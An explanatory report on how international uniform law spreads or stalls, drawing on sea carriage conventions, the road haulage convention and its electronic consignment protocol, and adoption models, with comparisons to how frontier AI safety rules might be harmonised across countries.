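# Why some harmonised technology rules spread across legal systems and others stall, and what this implies for AI safety rules

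## What uniform rules are and what counts as spreading

Uniform law consists of rules written so that several states can apply the same text to the same matter, such as a sale, a loan or the carriage of cargo. Some of these texts have spread across most of the trading world, while others have been adopted by almost no states. *The Dossier*, compiled in 2023 by the Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, lists 89 ratifications of the Hague Rules of 1924, a treaty on what a sea carrier owes for lost or damaged cargo. The Rotterdam Rules of 2008, written to replace them, have five.

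### Why states want common rules, and who drafts them

Suppose a seller in Brazil and a buyer in Poland disagree over a faulty machine. They may first have to settle which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law those courts will apply. Each country has its own rules for choosing between laws, known as private international law, and the choice can decide who wins. Careful firms name a governing law in the contract, but many firms do not, as Evans noted in *Uniform Law* (1994) while he was secretary-general of UNIDROIT, a body that drafts uniform texts. A common sales law makes the outcome easier for those firms to predict.

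Foreseeability is the oldest argument for uniform law. The newer, economic argument is that firms that don't have to study foreign law spend less on each deal and so trade more. The claim that they trade more is weaker than its long use suggests. In *Future Directions of Legal Harmonisation and Law Reform*, Estrella Faria (2009) conceded that nobody had shown empirically that removing differences between laws makes trade grow, although he was another UNIDROIT secretary-general and had good reason to claim otherwise. A government that doubts the gain has little reason to spend parliamentary time on a treaty about bills of lading.

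States sometimes have a different motive because they have no law on the subject. When governments agreed the Warsaw Convention on air transport in 1929, hardly any country had legislated on the liability of airlines. Evans reports the argument that this made the drafters' task easier, since no delegation had to give up a rule of its own.

Most of the texts in this report come from five bodies. The CMI is private, so it can draft but not legislate. It worked on the Hague Rules from 1907 to 1921, and governments then turned its draft into a treaty. UNIDROIT, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law, is an intergovernmental body founded in 1926 and based in Rome. The United Nations General Assembly created UNCITRAL, its Commission on International Trade Law, in 1966. According to UNCITRAL's *Highlights from 2025 NLA Activities* (2026), the commission is now responsible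 for 14 conventions, 21 model laws and 40 other texts. The Hague Conference on Private International Law works mainly on which court hears a case, which law applies, and how authorities in different countries help each other, for example in returning abducted children. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in Geneva, handles road transport and vehicle standards.

These bodies often pass work to one another, and the handovers take time. UNIDROIT (2024) records that it finished a draft convention on carrying passengers by road in 1969. States adopted the convention under UNECE in 1973, and it entered into force in 1994.

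### The forms a uniform rule can take

A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, and they usually accept it as a whole. A model law is a non-binding text written like a statute, which a legislature may enact in full, in part or with changes. On its mandate page, UNCITRAL calls the effect of a convention "unification" and the effect of a model law "harmonization", meaning that domestic laws change enough to become more predictable for foreigners without becoming identical.

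Principles, such as the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, first published in 1994, are general rules that no parliament has to enact. Two firms can write them into an agreement, arbitrators can turn to them, and a judge may use them to fill a gap in a convention. Jürgen Basedow, in *The International Unification of Private Law in the Era of Globalization* (2017), held that model laws and principles bring national laws closer but do not unify them. Estrella Faria advised drafters to keep conventions for matters that need strict uniformity, because a convention that few states ratify discredits the method.

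A technical regulation is a detailed product specification, together with the tests that show whether a product meets it. The leading example is the UNECE agreement of 1958 on vehicles. This treaty is a framework for a growing set of regulations on parts such as brakes and lamps, and each party chooses which to apply. A committee of all the parties writes and updates the regulations, according to the revised text that the European Commission (2015) published. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 35 of the 62 parties were present and voting when the committee adopted an amendment in March 2026. A classical convention has no such committee, so each state must ratify each change.

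### From draft to judgment

The Rotterdam Rules show the stages a convention passes through. The CMI began listing the faults of the older sea carriage rules in 1988 and gave UNCITRAL a draft in 2001. A working group of state delegates negotiated it until 2008, and the UN General Assembly adopted the final text on 11 December that year. The convention opened for signature at a ceremony in Rotterdam on 23 September 2009.

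Signature shows support, but it does not bind a state to apply the rules. That requires ratification, which usually follows approval by a parliament. A state that never signed can achieve the same result in one step by acceding, as Benin did in 2019. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Carriage of Goods*, 25 states have signed the Rotterdam Rules and four of them have ratified, so five states have ratified or acceded, including Benin.

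Even those five are not bound yet. A convention binds no one until it reaches its entry-into-force threshold, a set number (and sometimes kind) of ratifications. The Rotterdam Rules need 20, and Maritimafrica's *The Rotterdam Rules* adds that a further year must pass after the twentieth. Thresholds vary a good deal. The 2022 convention on judicial sales of ships needs only three parties, yet UNCITRAL (2025) reported that it had 31 signatories and one party at the end of 2024.

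Once a convention is in force, each party has to make it part of its own law. Courts in some countries apply certain treaties directly, while elsewhere parliament must pass a statute that repeats or incorporates the text. The United Kingdom generally uses a statute. The United States does either, depending on the treaty. Its courts apply the UN sales convention of 1980 directly, but Congress put the Hague Rules into a statute. Basedow, who gives these examples in *Uniform Interpretation of Uniform Private Law Conventions* (2024), stressed that achieving uniformity still takes work after the negotiations end. The judges who then apply the text have different training, and most conventions have no common supreme court above them.

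### Four ways to measure spread

The simplest measure of spread is the number of states that have adopted a text, but that number is easy to misread. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* has 86 entries for states that ratified, acceded to or succeeded to the Hague Rules, slightly below the CMI's 89. Fifteen of those states, including Japan, Italy and the United Kingdom, later renounced the treaty, most of them to adopt a later version or a rival text. Britain accounts for 24 of the entries through a single decision on 2 December 1930 to bring in territories that have since become independent states. Counts of model laws are looser still. UNCITRAL lists 93 states for its model law on arbitration, but the figure covers any legislation "based on or influenced by" the model.

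A second measure is the share of trade that a text covers, since a plain count of states gives Togo the same weight as the United States. When 20 states had signed the Rotterdam Rules, Maritime Professional's *20th Signature on Rotterdam Rules* reported that they accounted for more than a quarter of world trade. But of the five states that went on to join, only Spain is a large trading economy. Coverage also depends on how a text defines its scope. The Rotterdam Rules would apply to a shipment if its place of receipt, loading, discharge or delivery were in a member state, so a single ratification would reach cargo moving to and from countries that had not ratified, though courts in those countries might not apply the rules.

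The third measure is use by firms. The UN sales convention lets the parties to a contract exclude it or vary almost any of its provisions. By 1994 some forty states had joined, including five of the G7 economies, which Evans called an extraordinary number for such a young private law treaty. But he also thought that a party astute enough to choose its governing law might well exclude the convention. Ratification therefore makes the convention available, but how much of a country's trade it governs depends on how often firms exclude it in their contracts.

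The last test, and the one that matters most to someone with a lawsuit, is whether courts decide like cases alike. A shared text does not guarantee this. The 1930 Geneva convention on bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay, presumes that a guarantor who signs without naming the person whose debt the signature covers meant the drawer, who issued the bill. Basedow describes how the French supreme court treated that presumption as final, while its German counterpart allowed evidence to the contrary. A guarantor could therefore owe money in France and nothing in Germany.

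A rule can spread widely by one measure and little by another. In an invented example, forty states that together account for 70 per cent of world trade in machine parts ratify a convention on the sale of those parts. It requires buyers to report defects within a "reasonable time". The three largest manufacturers dislike this vagueness and exclude the convention in their standard terms, so it governs about one contract in ten. Under the contracts it does govern, a buyer in one member state reports a cracked gear after six weeks and recovers the price, while a buyer in another reports an identical crack after six weeks and loses because the courts there read "reasonable" as one month. The convention does very well by number of states and share of trade, poorly by use, and worse by uniformity of results. Conversely, a trade association's standard contract could be used by nearly every firm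 without the backing of any state.

### Uniformity, convergence and mutual recognition

Two countries can have the same rule without having uniform law. According to Basedow's *Uniform Law* (2024), uniform law requires a shared intention that the rule should be, and stay, common to all the territories involved. Turkey took its code of obligations from Switzerland in 1926 because the Swiss code was modern, clear and available in several languages, but the Turkish legislature had no plan to keep the two codes the same. Basedow also distinguishes law from programmes. A treaty clause in which states promise to "strengthen co-operation" may be a useful step towards rules, but it gives a court nothing to apply.

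Convergence is broader than uniformity. Legal systems converge when they move towards similar duties, whether or not they share a text and whether or not anyone intended it. As Basedow observed, two courts may even reach the same result by different routes, one treating a claim as a breach of contract and the other as a civil wrong. Fragmentation is the opposite, where different rules for the same conduct persist or multiply.

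Under mutual recognition, a state accepts another state's approval in place of its own check. The vehicle agreement combines this with common rules, so a party that applies the headlamp regulation, for example, accepts headlamps that another such party has tested and approved. Mutual recognition and common rules can also exist separately. A state can accept goods made to a foreign rule that differs from its own if it trusts the foreign regulator, and two states with identical rules can still each insist on doing their own tests. Repeating tests under identical rules may cost a manufacturer more than meeting different rules under mutual recognition.

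### AI safety rules beside uniform law

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, meant to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Some laws and bills require a developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reporting rules require the developer to tell an authority, within a fixed period, about events such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of control. In an outside audit, a third party checks whether the company has followed its own framework or the law. International statements such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 are programmes in Basedow's sense and impose none of these duties.

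Testing before release can mean that the company runs its own evaluations or that a government institute gets early access to the model. A threshold of computing power determines who bears the other duties. It is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's frontier AI law of 2025. Legislatures can copy a number exactly, at least on paper. Audits and tests are harder to make uniform, because two countries would also have to agree on who is competent to carry them out and what counts as a pass. But they are the duties that lend themselves to mutual recognition, much as a headlamp test does.

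AI safety rules are an imperfect match for uniform law, mainly because different bodies apply them. Basedow pointed out that government agencies apply most treaties, while independent national courts apply uniform law conventions in disputes between private parties. AI safety rules are mostly applied by agencies, which supervise developers and impose penalties. This may make consistent application easier, because a government can tell its regulator, but not its judges, how to read an international commitment. But it also makes enforcement less reliable. A merchant whose cargo arrives ruined has a reason to sue under the Hague Rules whatever the government thinks of the carrier. A regulator, however, can go easy on a developer that its own country prizes, and people at risk abroad may have no way to make it act. A developer and its customers also cannot contract out of a safety duty, as a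 buyer and seller can with the sales convention, so a high rate of use by firms would be weaker evidence that they like the rule.

The gap is narrower for some uniform texts than for others. Herbert Kronke, another former head of UNIDROIT, wrote in his foreword to Basedow's book that private law instruments increasingly contain regulatory elements, such as registries, technical standards and cooperation between agencies. The vehicle regulations go further, since public authorities approve the product before anyone may sell it. That makes them a closer precedent for testing AI models before release than any convention on cargo.

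## How each country's adoption makes the next one more worthwhile

A country can gain from a uniform text because the text is better than its present law, or simply because its trading partners use the same text. *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law* (Kozuka 2007) calls the first gain normative and the second non-normative. Kozuka's example of a purely non-normative gain is driving on the same side of the road. Neither side is the better rule, so he gives two states a payoff of 10 each if they drive on the same side and −5 each if they do not, which makes matching worth 15 to each. Yet Britain and continental Europe still drive on different sides, apparently because the gain would not justify the switch.

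### When a state adopts

Economists call a gain that grows with the number of users a network effect. On the network argument for uniform law, a state adopts a text when

*s* + (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ) > *c*

Here *s* is what the state would gain from the text if no other country adopted it. It is positive if the text improves on the state's present law and negative if the text is worse. Each *b* is the extra gain from one partner that has already adopted, and *n* is the number of those partners. A neighbour with heavy cross-border traffic has a large *b*, and a distant country with little trade has a *b* close to zero. The last term, *c*, is the cost of changing the law, which includes parliamentary time, new paperwork and the loss of old judgments that lawyers could rely on, since a new text starts with few cases interpreting it.

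Suppose five states, A to E, each lose 5 by adopting a rule and gain 2 for every partner that has adopted it. Whatever their partners do, adopting it also brings them gains of 6, 4, 2, 0 and −2 respectively.

| State | Own gain | Partners already in | Gain from partners | Total gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
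| E | −2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

All five adopt in turn, including E, which thinks the text worse than its own law. If A's own gain were 4 instead of 6, no state would adopt first, because the highest own gain would be 4 and the cost is 5. Yet if all five adopted, each would come out ahead, A and B by 7, C by 5, D by 3 and E by 1. A and B could break the deadlock by adopting together. Each would then gain 4 + 2 = 6 against a cost of 5, and C, D and E would follow as before.

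So a text that nobody ratifies may be only slightly less attractive than one that everybody ratifies. A chain of adoptions can also stop partway. If A's own gain is 6 again but C's is 0 instead of 2, A and B adopt and the other three stay out. The example assumes that governments consider only the partners that have already adopted. A government confident that the others would follow could go first even if its own gain were 4.

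It can make sense for E to accept a worse law, as a numerical example from Kozuka shows. Buyers in one state have a good contract law at home, but they deal with sellers in another state whose law lets a seller escape its obligations in one case out of a hundred. A buyer expects 502 from a deal under the home law, 198 under the sellers' law and 302 under a mediocre uniform law. If the sellers are usually strong enough to insist on their own law, the buyers' state does well to adopt the uniform law, because its buyers would otherwise usually expect only 198.

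Kozuka nonetheless doubts that many states will adopt a text just to have the same law as other states. Firms can deal with most differences between commercial laws in their contracts, which makes each *b* small. He expects network effects to be strongest for procedural treaties, such as the New York Convention, under which courts in member states enforce arbitration awards from abroad. He presents a theoretical model and does not test it empirically.

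### Coordination problems and collective action problems

The stalled version of the example is a coordination problem, in which each state wants to follow the rule as long as enough others do. The table below shows A and B from that version, whose own gains are 4 each. Each cell gives A's net gain, then B's.

| | B adopts | B keeps its law |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps its law** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

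A collective action problem can look much the same from outside, because in both cases every state would gain if all adopted, but none does. Suppose states A and B share a sea, and the rule forbids ships to dump oil in it. A state loses 5 by adopting, but each adoption makes the sea cleaner, which is worth 3 to each state whether or not it has adopted.

| | B adopts | B keeps its law |
|---|---|---|
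| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A keeps its law** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If A is sure that B will adopt the commercial text, A does best by adopting it too, which brings 1 instead of 0. With the oil rule, however, A does best by staying out whether or not B adopts. If B adopts, staying out brings A 3 instead of 1.

An entry-into-force threshold therefore works well for coordination. With a threshold of two, A can ratify the commercial text with little risk, since the text binds A only if B ratifies too. The threshold does less for the oil rule. If ten states border the sea and the threshold is five, each state would prefer to be among the five that stay out. To get all ten to join, the members have to penalise outsiders, pay them or deny them some benefit. Some AI safety rules may also pose collective action problems, if a country that restrains its developers bears the burden alone but makes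 every country safer.

Coordination can also involve conflict over which rule to share. Kozuka calls his driving example a "battle of the sexes", the usual name for a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. The payoffs in his example are equal, so it leaves out that conflict. Delegations negotiating a convention often prefer different rules, because each would like the common rule to resemble its own law.

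### The road haulage convention

If uniform law has network effects, they should appear in road haulage between countries that share land borders. The main treaty is the Convention on the Contract for the International Carriage of Goods by Road (CMR), signed in Geneva in 1956. It covers the haulier's liability for loss, damage and delay, and the consignment note, which records the goods taken on board and who they are for. Before 1956, several national laws could govern a single journey, according to *CMR at 70* (2026) by IRU, the world road transport federation. IRU puts traffic under the convention at about 280 million operations a year. Firms can opt out of the UN sales convention but not the CMR, so membership is a better guide to use for the CMR, though national courts have not always interpreted its text the same way.

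Article 1 of the CMR convention, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *CMR Carriage*, covers any paid haul between two countries if at least one of them is a party. In 1965, for example, France was a party and Spain was not, so a French court had to apply the convention to a load of oranges sent from Valencia to Paris, but a Spanish court did not.

This scope rule changes the terms of the formula by raising the own gain of a state that joins early, since its courts can apply one text to every haul to or from another country. But it lowers the gain from joining later, because the members' courts already apply the convention to an outsider's trade with them. Joining late still means that the courts at both ends apply the same convention, so the result no longer depends on whether the owner of the oranges sues in Paris or Valencia.

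The convention needed five parties to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the contract for the International Carriage of Goods by Road* lists Yugoslavia (1958), France (1959), Austria and the Netherlands (1960) and Italy, whose accession in April 1961 brought the convention into force that July. Italy borders France, Austria and Yugoslavia, so four of the five formed a continuous block. Germany and Belgium, which lie between that block and the Netherlands, had both joined by the end of 1962. Even willing states were slow to ratify. Germany signed in 1956, but its government sent a ratification bill to parliament only in June 1959 (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 19. Mai 1956*, 1959), and the country ratified in November 1961.

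By the end of 1970 the convention had 16 parties, all in Europe. Eleven former Soviet republics acceded between 1993 and 1999. Countries along the roads to the east also joined: Türkiye in 1995, Iran in 1998, Pakistan in 2019 and Afghanistan in 2020. The convention now has 58 parties, and the database records no renunciation, whereas fifteen states have left the Hague Rules.

This order of joining fits the network argument, but other explanations fit it too. Eight of the 58 members are successors to Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia that kept an existing membership, so they did not face the choice in the formula. Article 42 partly explains the regional pattern because it limits membership to countries that belong to UNECE or take part in its work, a limit Hungary called discriminatory in 1970. Some dates also fit the network argument badly. Portugal joined in 1969, five years before Spain, its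 only land neighbour, and Ireland joined in 1991, 24 years after the United Kingdom. The scope rule may explain both cases, since Portugal got some benefit without Spain, and Irish trade with members already had some cover before Ireland joined. The United States and Canada fit the network argument better, since they belong to UNECE but have no road connection to a member and have never joined.

### The electronic consignment note

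The convention requires a consignment note in three signed originals. A 2008 protocol, known as e-CMR, lets firms use an electronic note with the same legal effect. Only parties to the convention may join the protocol, and the threshold was again five, according to the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on the Contract for the International Carriage* (2024).

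According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on the Contract for the International Carriage*, the protocol took effect in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Latvia, Bulgaria and Lithuania in June 2011. Of these countries, only Latvia and Lithuania share a border. Spain followed two months later, when none of its neighbours had joined. Antov's *Possibilities for Application of e-CMR from a Customs Point of View* reports that practical use began in January 2017 with a haul between Spain and France. The protocol took effect for France that same month.

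The protocol then gained parties faster than the convention had, with 29 ten years after entry into force against the convention's 16 at the same age. Joining required less, since the protocol does not change the liability rules and every candidate already belonged to the convention. IRU's *Digital wave in the Balkans* (2026) counted Serbia, which acceded in August 2026, as the 43rd member, but the Dutch Treaty Database entries add up to 42. The extra one may be Belgium, which signed in 2008 but has never ratified.

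Several of these countries seem to have joined in response to their neighbours. When Germany joined in January 2022, seven of its nine neighbours were already parties. The four states that joined in 2026 (Albania, North Macedonia, Montenegro and Serbia) form a block in the Western Balkans and did so within four months of one another. But all four also hope to enter the European Union, which has passed a regulation requiring authorities to accept electronic freight information, so they may have joined to align with the EU rather than because their neighbours did.

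Sixteen parties to the convention, including Kazakhstan, have not joined the protocol. Russia joined in 2018. Both countries apply the convention to a haul from Russia to Kazakhstan, but the protocol has no equivalent of the convention's article 1 to specify which of them must have joined. While a Russian court has to treat an electronic note as equal to paper for any contract under the convention, a Kazakh court does not have to. Without a note, the contract remains valid under article 4, but the haulier may be unable to prove what it loaded and in what condition. The safe course is to carry paper as well. In a presentation on the protocol, Hemeleers (2022) described the paper note as mandatory unless the countries concerned had joined.

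Transit countries matter as well. Russia and Uzbekistan are both parties, but a truck between them normally crosses Kazakhstan. According to TransFollow, a company that sells electronic notes, a load that passed through a country outside the protocol needed a paper note on board, even if every other country on the route had joined. Uzbekistan's accession is therefore worth little to a Russian haulier on that road until Kazakhstan joins too. The formula adds up the gains from each partner, so it overstates the benefit on such routes.

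Kazakhstan and Russia have partly got round this. In October 2026 they began their first haul with an electronic consignment note, in a Eurasian Economic Union pilot that relies on electronic signatures and a trusted third party (Российская газета, *В ЕАЭС вводятся электронные накладные e-CMR*, 2026). Kazakhstan's vice-minister of transport had said in April that the country was in the final stage of joining the protocol (Usmanova, *Kazakhstan nearing accession to e-CMR convention*, 2026).

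Many countries have also joined the protocol without using it. Antov reported in 2020 that only six of the 27 parties worked with electronic notes. UNECE's *Recommended conceptual and functional specifications of the future eCMR system(s)* (2025), the report of an expert group, attributes this to article 5 of the protocol, which leaves the firms in each contract to agree how they will issue, transfer and amend the note. The drafters took this article from a draft of the Rotterdam Rules for shipping. The group estimates that no more than ten carriers do 80 per cent of the work in shipping, so they could settle on common procedures. Road haulage has thousands of carriers, many of them tiny, and they cannot do the same. The protocol therefore depends on a software network that is still fragmented. Antov counted 11 accredited providers in the Benelux countries alone, and IRU set up a group in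 2026 to get the competing systems to exchange data.

### A statistical test on American states

Dates of accession cannot show whether a country joined because its neighbour did or because of something else the two have in common. Smythe (2008), in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*, tried to separate these explanations for the United States, where each state makes its own sales law. The contracts scholar Samuel Williston drafted the Uniform Sales Act of 1906 to give the states a common text, and 34 of the 48 adopted it between 1906 and 1947.

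Smythe used a hazard model with 393 observations to estimate the chance that a state that had not yet adopted would do so in a given period. He related this chance to the number of neighbouring states that had already adopted, and to the number of adopters on the same major railway or waterway. To separate the two influences, he excluded neighbours on the same route from the neighbour count. He also counted only adoptions up to the end of the previous year, because two states that adopt in the same year may be influencing each other. The model also included whether a state belonged to the manufacturing core of the Northeast and Midwest, had a bar association and had yet entered the union.

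In the basic model, each earlier adoption by a neighbour multiplied a state's odds of adoption by 1.8, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 17 per cent. Each earlier adopter on the same railway or waterway multiplied the odds by only 1.12, but states had many more of these links than neighbours, and six such adopters would roughly double the odds. States in the manufacturing core had about six times the odds of other states. This fits the formula, since states whose factories sold across state lines had the most to gain from a common law.

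The South did not follow the pattern. Only two southern states, Arkansas and Tennessee, adopted the Act. When Smythe allowed for a lower rate of adoption there, the national neighbour effect fell from 1.8 to 1.44. When he estimated the effect for the South alone, he could not detect one. He attributes this to southern resistance to legal unification and, in most southern states, poor links to the national transport network. In the formula, resistance raises *c* and poor links lower each *b*, but the regression cannot show how much each contributed.

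The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Smythe tested at the 90 per cent level, and the neighbour effect of 1.44 would fail the more usual 95 per cent test. The large effect of not yet being a state comes entirely from Arizona, which adopted the Act in 1907 and entered the union in 1912. His draft also gives the same measure of fit for three different models, probably because of a copying error. The published version, *Transaction Costs, Neighborhood Effects, and the Diffusion of the Uniform Sales Act* (Smythe, 2008), still ranks neighbourhood effects among the most important factors, but says only that transport "may" have played a role.

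Neighbours can also adopt the same law because they have similar economies or because the same lawyers lobbied both legislatures, and the model controls for only part of this. The effect is unlikely to be the same size for treaties. American legislatures shared a language and, except for Louisiana, a legal tradition, so changing their sales law was easier for them than joining CMR would be for a country with no legal history in common with the existing members.

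## Winners and losers in the sea carriage rules from Hague to Rotterdam

For rules on sea cargo, a state's own gain in the adoption formula can easily be negative. A rule on who pays for lost or damaged goods moves money between shipowners and cargo owners, so a country whose firms mostly own ships may lose from a text that benefits a country whose firms mostly hire them. Governments agreed on three different ways to divide these costs, in 1924, 1978 and 2008, and the texts won very different levels of support.

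### The bill of lading and the quarrel over it

A bill of lading is the document a sea carrier issues when it takes charge of goods. It is a receipt and evidence of the contract of carriage. If the bill is negotiable, whoever holds it can claim the goods, so a coffee exporter in Brazil can sell a cargo that is already at sea by passing the bill to a buyer in Poland. The buyer is then bound by terms it never negotiated. In the nineteenth century, carriers printed clauses on their bills that excused them from most losses, even those their own crews caused. Cargo owners wanted duties that no clause could remove. Carriers replied, as they still do, that cargo owners can insure their goods and that more liability would only raise freight rates.

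### The bargain of 1924

Countries that sent much of their exports on foreign ships were the first to legislate. The US Harter Act of 1893 voided clauses that excused a carrier's negligence in loading and caring for cargo. In return, a carrier that had taken proper care to make its ship seaworthy was not liable for the crew's errors in navigation. New Zealand followed in 1903, Australia in 1904 and Canada in 1910. Carriers then had a reason to want common rules, since each new national law could be harsher than the last.

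Shipowners would have preferred voluntary rules. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had published a model bill of lading in 1882, and in September 1921 its maritime committee adopted a set of rules at The Hague for firms to write into their bills. According to the Comité Maritime International (CMI), cargo owners objected, and a diplomatic conference in Brussels recast the rules as a binding convention in August 1924. It was the first international convention to restrict freedom of contract in sea carriage.

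The Hague Rules require a carrier to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy, to crew and equip it properly, and to make the holds fit for the cargo. No clause in the bill of lading can remove these duties. In exchange, carriers kept a long list of defences, which the drafters based on clauses already common in such bills. The most valuable defence covers errors in navigating or managing the ship. Carriers also got a package limitation, which capped what they pay for lost or damaged cargo at £100 per package.

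Both sides could accept this because, without a convention, carriers faced more laws like the Harter Act, and cargo owners in most countries got whatever terms the carrier printed. Carriers still gained more, and some Americans thought the deal too generous to them. In 1924 Senator Charles McNary of Oregon introduced a bill that would have made carriers liable for navigation errors and responsible for goods from receipt to delivery. Congress did not enact a version of the Hague Rules until 1936, but by 1968 the convention had 73 parties, including most of the major maritime nations.

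### Hamburg moves the line towards cargo owners

At UNCITRAL's first session, in 1968, Chile asked for the law on sea carriage to be revised. A working group of the UN Conference on Trade and Development, where developing countries had strong influence, then called for a new convention with a more balanced division of risk. UNCITRAL drafted one, and a conference in Hamburg adopted it in March 1978.

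The Hamburg Rules replace the list of defences with a single test. The carrier pays for loss, damage or delay that occurs while it is in charge of the goods, unless it proves that it and its staff took all measures that could reasonably be required to prevent it. A navigation error is no longer a defence. UNCITRAL's secretariat, in a 1988 note on the convention, argued that the old defence dated from when owners could not communicate with ships at sea, and that road and rail carriers had no such defence. The rules also cover goods in port before loading and after discharge, when, by one estimate in the note, most loss and damage occurs.

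The Hamburg Rules raised the cap to 835 special drawing rights (SDR) per package or 2.5 SDR per kilogram, whichever is higher. The International Monetary Fund values the SDR from a basket of major currencies. If a 200 kg crate of machine parts worth 2,000 SDR is ruined because an officer misreads a chart, its owner gets nothing from the carrier under the Hague Rules but 835 SDR under the Hamburg Rules, since the weight formula would give only 500 SDR.

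By February 1988 twelve states, including Egypt, Morocco, Chile and Hungary, had joined the Hamburg Rules. The convention needed 20 parties and entered into force on 1 November 1992, fourteen years after its adoption. Wikipedia's *Hamburg Rules* entry listed 36 parties in July 2025. None is a G20 country, and twelve, including Austria, Paraguay and Zambia, are landlocked. According to a paper for the OSCE, a European security organisation, the convention covered 5 per cent of world trade when it had 34 parties.

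This pattern is what one would expect if shipowning countries refused to pay for cargo owners' gains, but that refusal does not explain why so many countries that depend on foreign ships also stayed out. Australia never joined, although it had legislated for its exporters in 1904. The CMI records that during the 1990s governments began to doubt that the leading trading nations would ever adopt the Hamburg Rules, and that Australia and several other countries put parts of them into their own law instead. Such a country could have the terms it liked without waiting for others, and it gained little uniformity by joining a convention that its main trading partners had rejected. Liberia is a party, although it has one of the world's largest ship registers. Foreigners own most of the ships on that register, which may explain why the owners' losses did not weigh more heavily in Liberia's decision.

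### What the Rotterdam Rules offer each side

By the late 1990s the Hague Rules, two later amendments to them, the Hamburg Rules and various national mixtures were all in use, and American maritime lawyers were drafting a separate US statute. In 1997 the insurers who cover shipowners' liability asked the CMI to stop this effort. It declined, partly because the American plans showed how urgently a new common text was needed. The Americans eventually dropped their bill and joined the UNCITRAL talks. The threat of separate national laws had helped to produce the Hague Rules, but this time it receded before governments had to decide whether to ratify the new convention.

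The talks also began with a deal between the two sides. In September 2001 the National Industrial Transportation League, an association of about 700 American companies, mostly senders or receivers of freight, agreed on reform principles with the World Shipping Council, which represents container lines. In its 2009 response to European critics, the League called the deal a "package of compromises". According to a CMI booklet on the Rotterdam Rules, some former opponents of the Hamburg Rules came to accept some of their principles, while former supporters saw the value of keeping familiar Hague concepts and case law.

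| | Hague Rules (1924) | Hamburg Rules (1978) | Rotterdam Rules (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier liable for navigation errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Period covered | Loading to discharge | While the carrier has the goods, port to port | Receipt to delivery, which may be door to door |
| Cap on liability | £100 per package | 835 SDR per package or 2.5 SDR per kg | 875 SDR per package or 3 SDR per kg |
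| Late delivery | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the parties agreed a delivery time |

Under the Rotterdam Rules, cargo owners would gain much of what the Hamburg Rules had offered. The owner of the ruined crate would get 875 SDR. The Hague Rules require the carrier to make the ship seaworthy only before and at the start of the voyage, and they give claimants one year to sue. The Rotterdam Rules would extend the duty to the whole voyage and the time limit to two years. The CMI points out that several of these terms resemble McNary's bill of 1924. However, McNary wanted an absolute duty of seaworthiness, while the Rotterdam Rules require only due diligence.

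The door-to-door scope means one contract and one set of rules can cover a container's journey by truck, ship and train, as long as part of it is by sea. The convention also lets the carrier and shipper agree to use an electronic record, which then has the same effect as a paper document.

Carriers gained more freedom of contract through volume contracts, which the convention defines as contracts to carry a specified quantity of goods in a series of shipments over an agreed period. The parties may depart from most of the convention, including the liability cap, but they cannot remove the carrier's duty to keep the ship seaworthy or the shipper's duties on information and dangerous goods. American law already recognised similar agreements, called service contracts, and the League said that large and small shippers had used them for more than a decade.

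### The objections and the replies

The European Shippers' Council (2009), which represents some 100,000 companies, objected most strongly to volume contracts. The definition sets no minimum quantity, so the Council thought three containers in a year might qualify. It expected carriers to offer lower freight rates in return for reduced liability and to charge more to any shipper that refused, with small firms the least able to refuse.

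Eight former government delegates to the talks replied in *An Attempt to Clarify Certain Concerns* (Berlingieri, Fujita, von Ziegler and colleagues, 2009) that negotiators could not set a minimum because the right figure varied with the goods, the packing and the trade. Negotiators instead protected shippers by requiring a volume contract to state prominently that it departs from the convention, and by requiring the carrier to give the shipper the chance to contract on the convention's own terms. A buyer who receives the goods is not bound by the departures unless it expressly agrees to them.

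The delegates also wrote that the contract must be freely negotiated, which slightly overstates the protection. By the League's summary, a contract can either be individually negotiated or prominently mark the sections that depart from the convention, but a take-it-or-leave-it form cannot contain such departures. More importantly, the conditions don't stop a carrier from charging more for full protection. The League answered that shippers could go to a competitor and that carriers had a great deal of spare capacity. That was true in the recession of 2009, but the answer is less reassuring when ships are full.

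In October 2010 maritime lawyers and others issued the Montevideo Declaration, which urged Latin American governments not to ratify the Rotterdam Rules. The new cap was higher than the 666.67 SDR per package and 2 SDR per kilogram in the Hague Rules as amended in 1968, but the declaration called it a "radical decrease". *Montevideo Declaration: The Facts*, by Alba, Berlingieri, Delebecque and colleagues, cited evidence that even the older cap gave full compensation for over 90 per cent of shipments.

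The declaration made a stronger point when it said that some countries in the region, such as Brazil and Uruguay, did not allow carriers to limit their liability at all. Cargo owners there would lose their right to full compensation. Alba and colleagues answered that carriers recover the cost of unlimited liability through higher freight charges, so senders of ordinary goods would subsidise the few who send very valuable ones. That is a good argument for a cap, but it would not persuade a Brazilian exporter of expensive machinery, who would lose the subsidy.

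European shippers had a similar complaint about the door-to-door scope, since they were used to the road convention, CMR. The delegates pointed out that the new convention would give way to CMR if the damage happened only on the road leg. But often nobody can tell where the contents of a sealed container were damaged, and the Rotterdam cap would then apply. By the delegates' figures, this cap is better for shippers than CMR's for packages of up to 109 kg, so it is worse for heavier ones.

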